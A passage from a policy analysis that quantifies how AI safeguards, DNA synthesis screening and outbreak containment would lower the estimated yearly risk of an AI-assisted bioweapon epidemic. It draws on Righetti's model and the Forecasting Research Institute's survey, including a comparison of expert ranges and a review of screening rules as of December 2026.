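| The same, but screening does not stop people with doctorates | O | 0.68% |
| AI does not make more people willing to try | R | 0.68% |
| Faster containment halves the chance that an attack spreads | E | 0.56% |
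| Safeguards on AI and DNA screening together | L and O | 0.33% |
| Both of these and faster containment | L, O and E | 0.16% |

Together, three measures that each work half the time would bring the risk almost back to its level before AI, though none could do so alone. This calculation assumes that the measures work independently. If their failures are linked, the risk would be higher.

DNA screening and containment lower the risk slightly more here than safeguards on AI do, because they also reduce the risk that existed before AI. Even a perfect safeguard on AI models could only return the risk to its pre-AI level of 0.15%, while good screening could take it lower. The advantage shrinks if trained biologists can usually convince a supplier that their order is legitimate (fourth row).

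A safeguard that makes success less likely may also deter people from trying, which would lower R as well as L or O. In Righetti's model, changes in success and willingness can strongly reinforce each other. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only laboratory success among people with science or engineering degrees rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

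A safeguard can help even if it only causes delay. One estimate, based on past terrorist plots, other reference cases and the FRI survey, is that the number of people still trying falls by about half each time the effort required doubles. Of those who put in at least a month, about 16% would continue for six months and 8% for a year. If a safeguard turned a six-month project into a twelve-month one, about half of the attackers who would have lasted six months would therefore give up. FRI's forecasters expected people to give up faster, with about 15% continuing for six months and 5% for a year. However, those who carry on are the most persistent and the most likely to get past the next obstacle.

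Righetti's estimate of E is itself the product of a 40% chance that a suitable design is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it out, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. Limits on sensitive research and data affect the first two probabilities, and quarantine and early detection affect the third. If containment cut the third from 80% to 40%, that alone would halve E.

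Vaccines and hospital care mostly act on D. They save lives without changing the chance of an epidemic, at least by his definition, which counts any outbreak with more than 10,000 deaths. FRI's threshold is 100,000 deaths, so a vaccine that held an outbreak to 50,000 would lower FRI's probability but not his.

D also matters for biological AI models. In a second scenario, AI can also help find new viruses capable of causing a pandemic. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000 because the epidemics are worse. A policy aimed at biological design tools could therefore prevent most of the expected deaths even if it lowered the probability of an epidemic only slightly. FRI's survey had no equivalent question, so its 0.4% figure does not cover that danger.

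### Why the ranges are so wide

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters checked Righetti's estimates in March and April 2025. He recruited the experts partly for their differing views, and they included Kathleen Vogel, who regards AI-assisted bioweapons as a remote possibility. All 11 read a draft of his reasoning before giving their own figures, which made them better informed but may also have drawn their answers towards his.

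| Source | Yearly chance today (90% range) | With AI's help (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

The reviewers expected AI to add about half as much risk as he did. One reason is that they thought the number of people able to carry out an attack would rise to 350,000, while he estimated 981,000. These differences are small compared with the ranges around the estimates. His range for today extends above his central estimate for the AI scenario, and his range for the AI scenario extends down to his central estimate for today.

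Much of the uncertainty is about R, which affects both columns, so the overlap doesn't imply that AI might make no difference. If ten times as many people are willing to try as he thinks, the risk is ten times higher both with and without AI, and the ratio stays the same. Estimates of the proportion by which a policy would cut the risk are therefore more reliable than estimates of the risk itself. Whether the policy is worth adopting still depends on how large the risk is.

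R also has the thinnest evidence. Righetti based his estimate mainly on recorded cases of people seeking biological weapons and on the frequency of other rare kinds of violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents. He gave less weight to the much higher estimates from FRI's forecasters, some of which he thought unreasonable. He also suspects that public records miss many attempts. Intelligence agencies may be able to estimate R more accurately, but outsiders probably cannot.

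Multiplying the figures in his tables does not quite reproduce his results. His central estimates for attacks by the three groups are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% a year, which add up to 0.5%, yet he puts the combined figure at 1%. This is not necessarily an error, because he ran 100,000 simulations, each time drawing a value for every factor from its range, and the medians of such lopsided ranges need not add up to the median of the total.

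For example, suppose two groups each pose a risk that is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The median for each group is 0.1%, so the two medians add up to 0.2%. The median of the total risk is just over 1%, because at least one group is at 1% in five of the nine possible combinations.

A second difficulty is that his expected deaths don't match his other figures. His tables give 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Multiplying 2.5 million by the 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but he reports about 2,000. If the range follows a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail and is the default in his online calculator, its median is 1 million and its mean is about 2.7 million. His 2.5 million is therefore closer to a mean, and multiplying it by a median chance of an epidemic mixes two kinds of average. The policy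 table above has the same limitation, so its rows are better for comparing policies than for predicting the actual risk.

### The assumed safeguards and the real ones

By December 2026, governments and companies had put only part of FRI's assumed package in place.

| What the experts assumed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frontier models must have closed weights | Neither the United States nor the EU requires this, and the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones |
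| Frontier models have protection against jailbreaking | Leading companies provide it, mostly by choice, and expert testers still get past it |
| Major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | A US policy binds buyers with federal life-sciences funding; the EU has a proposal; British guidance is voluntary |

If "frontier" covers only the most advanced models, a government could require those to stay closed and still allow developers to publish slightly older ones. If open-weight models stay three months behind, that rule would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by three months. The experts presumably meant a more lasting restriction, because otherwise it is hard to see why closed weights would help much in 2028.

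The gap in screening may also matter more than the number of buyers it leaves out would suggest. Righetti considered this when the 2024 framework, which also worked through federal funding, was still in force. Federal money pays for about 61% of American research in biology and biomedicine, and many more laboratories receive at least some of it. Even so, he thought private demand might keep a few non-screening suppliers in business. In his example, cutting the number of such suppliers from ten to two perhaps does not remove much of the risk, because an attacker can still use one of the two. The example probably understates the benefit, since the attacker has to find one of them first.

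According to Righetti, the median expert in FRI's survey expected only about 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to obtain the DNA for a dangerous virus, even without mandatory screening. A large group put the share far higher, and some of them cited private tests of suppliers. A screening law should seem less valuable to experts near the median, who think it could stop only the one in ten who would otherwise succeed, than to those who think little stops people now.

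The formula for two layers shows roughly what a partly completed package would achieve. If each layer would stop two-thirds of the added risk when fully in place, but stops only one-third in its present form, four-ninths of the added risk would remain. The yearly risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario would then be 0.72%. Completing either layer would lower it to 0.51%, and completing both would lower it to 0.41%. The one-third is a guess. The scenario also assumes that AI already enables half of non-experts to make influenza, so these figures are not estimates of today's risk. When FRI questioned forecasters again after the laboratory trial, their median for 2028 was 0.2%.

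The same sums suggest which gap deserves attention first. Strengthening DNA screening from one-third to two-thirds would lower the yearly risk by:

- 0.11 percentage points if safeguards on AI stop two-thirds of the added risk;
- 0.21 points if they stop one-third;
- 0.32 points if they stop none.

A screening law would therefore lower the estimated probability about three times as much if safeguards on AI fail completely as it would if they work well. Open-weight models make that failure more likely, but a government can still extend screening to buyers it does not fund. The Belfer Center recommends screening every order longer than 50 nucleotides, including private ones, and requiring suppliers to report customers who fail the checks. Even if Congress passed such a law early in 2027, suppliers would have less than a year to comply before 2028, the year FRI's experts were forecasting.
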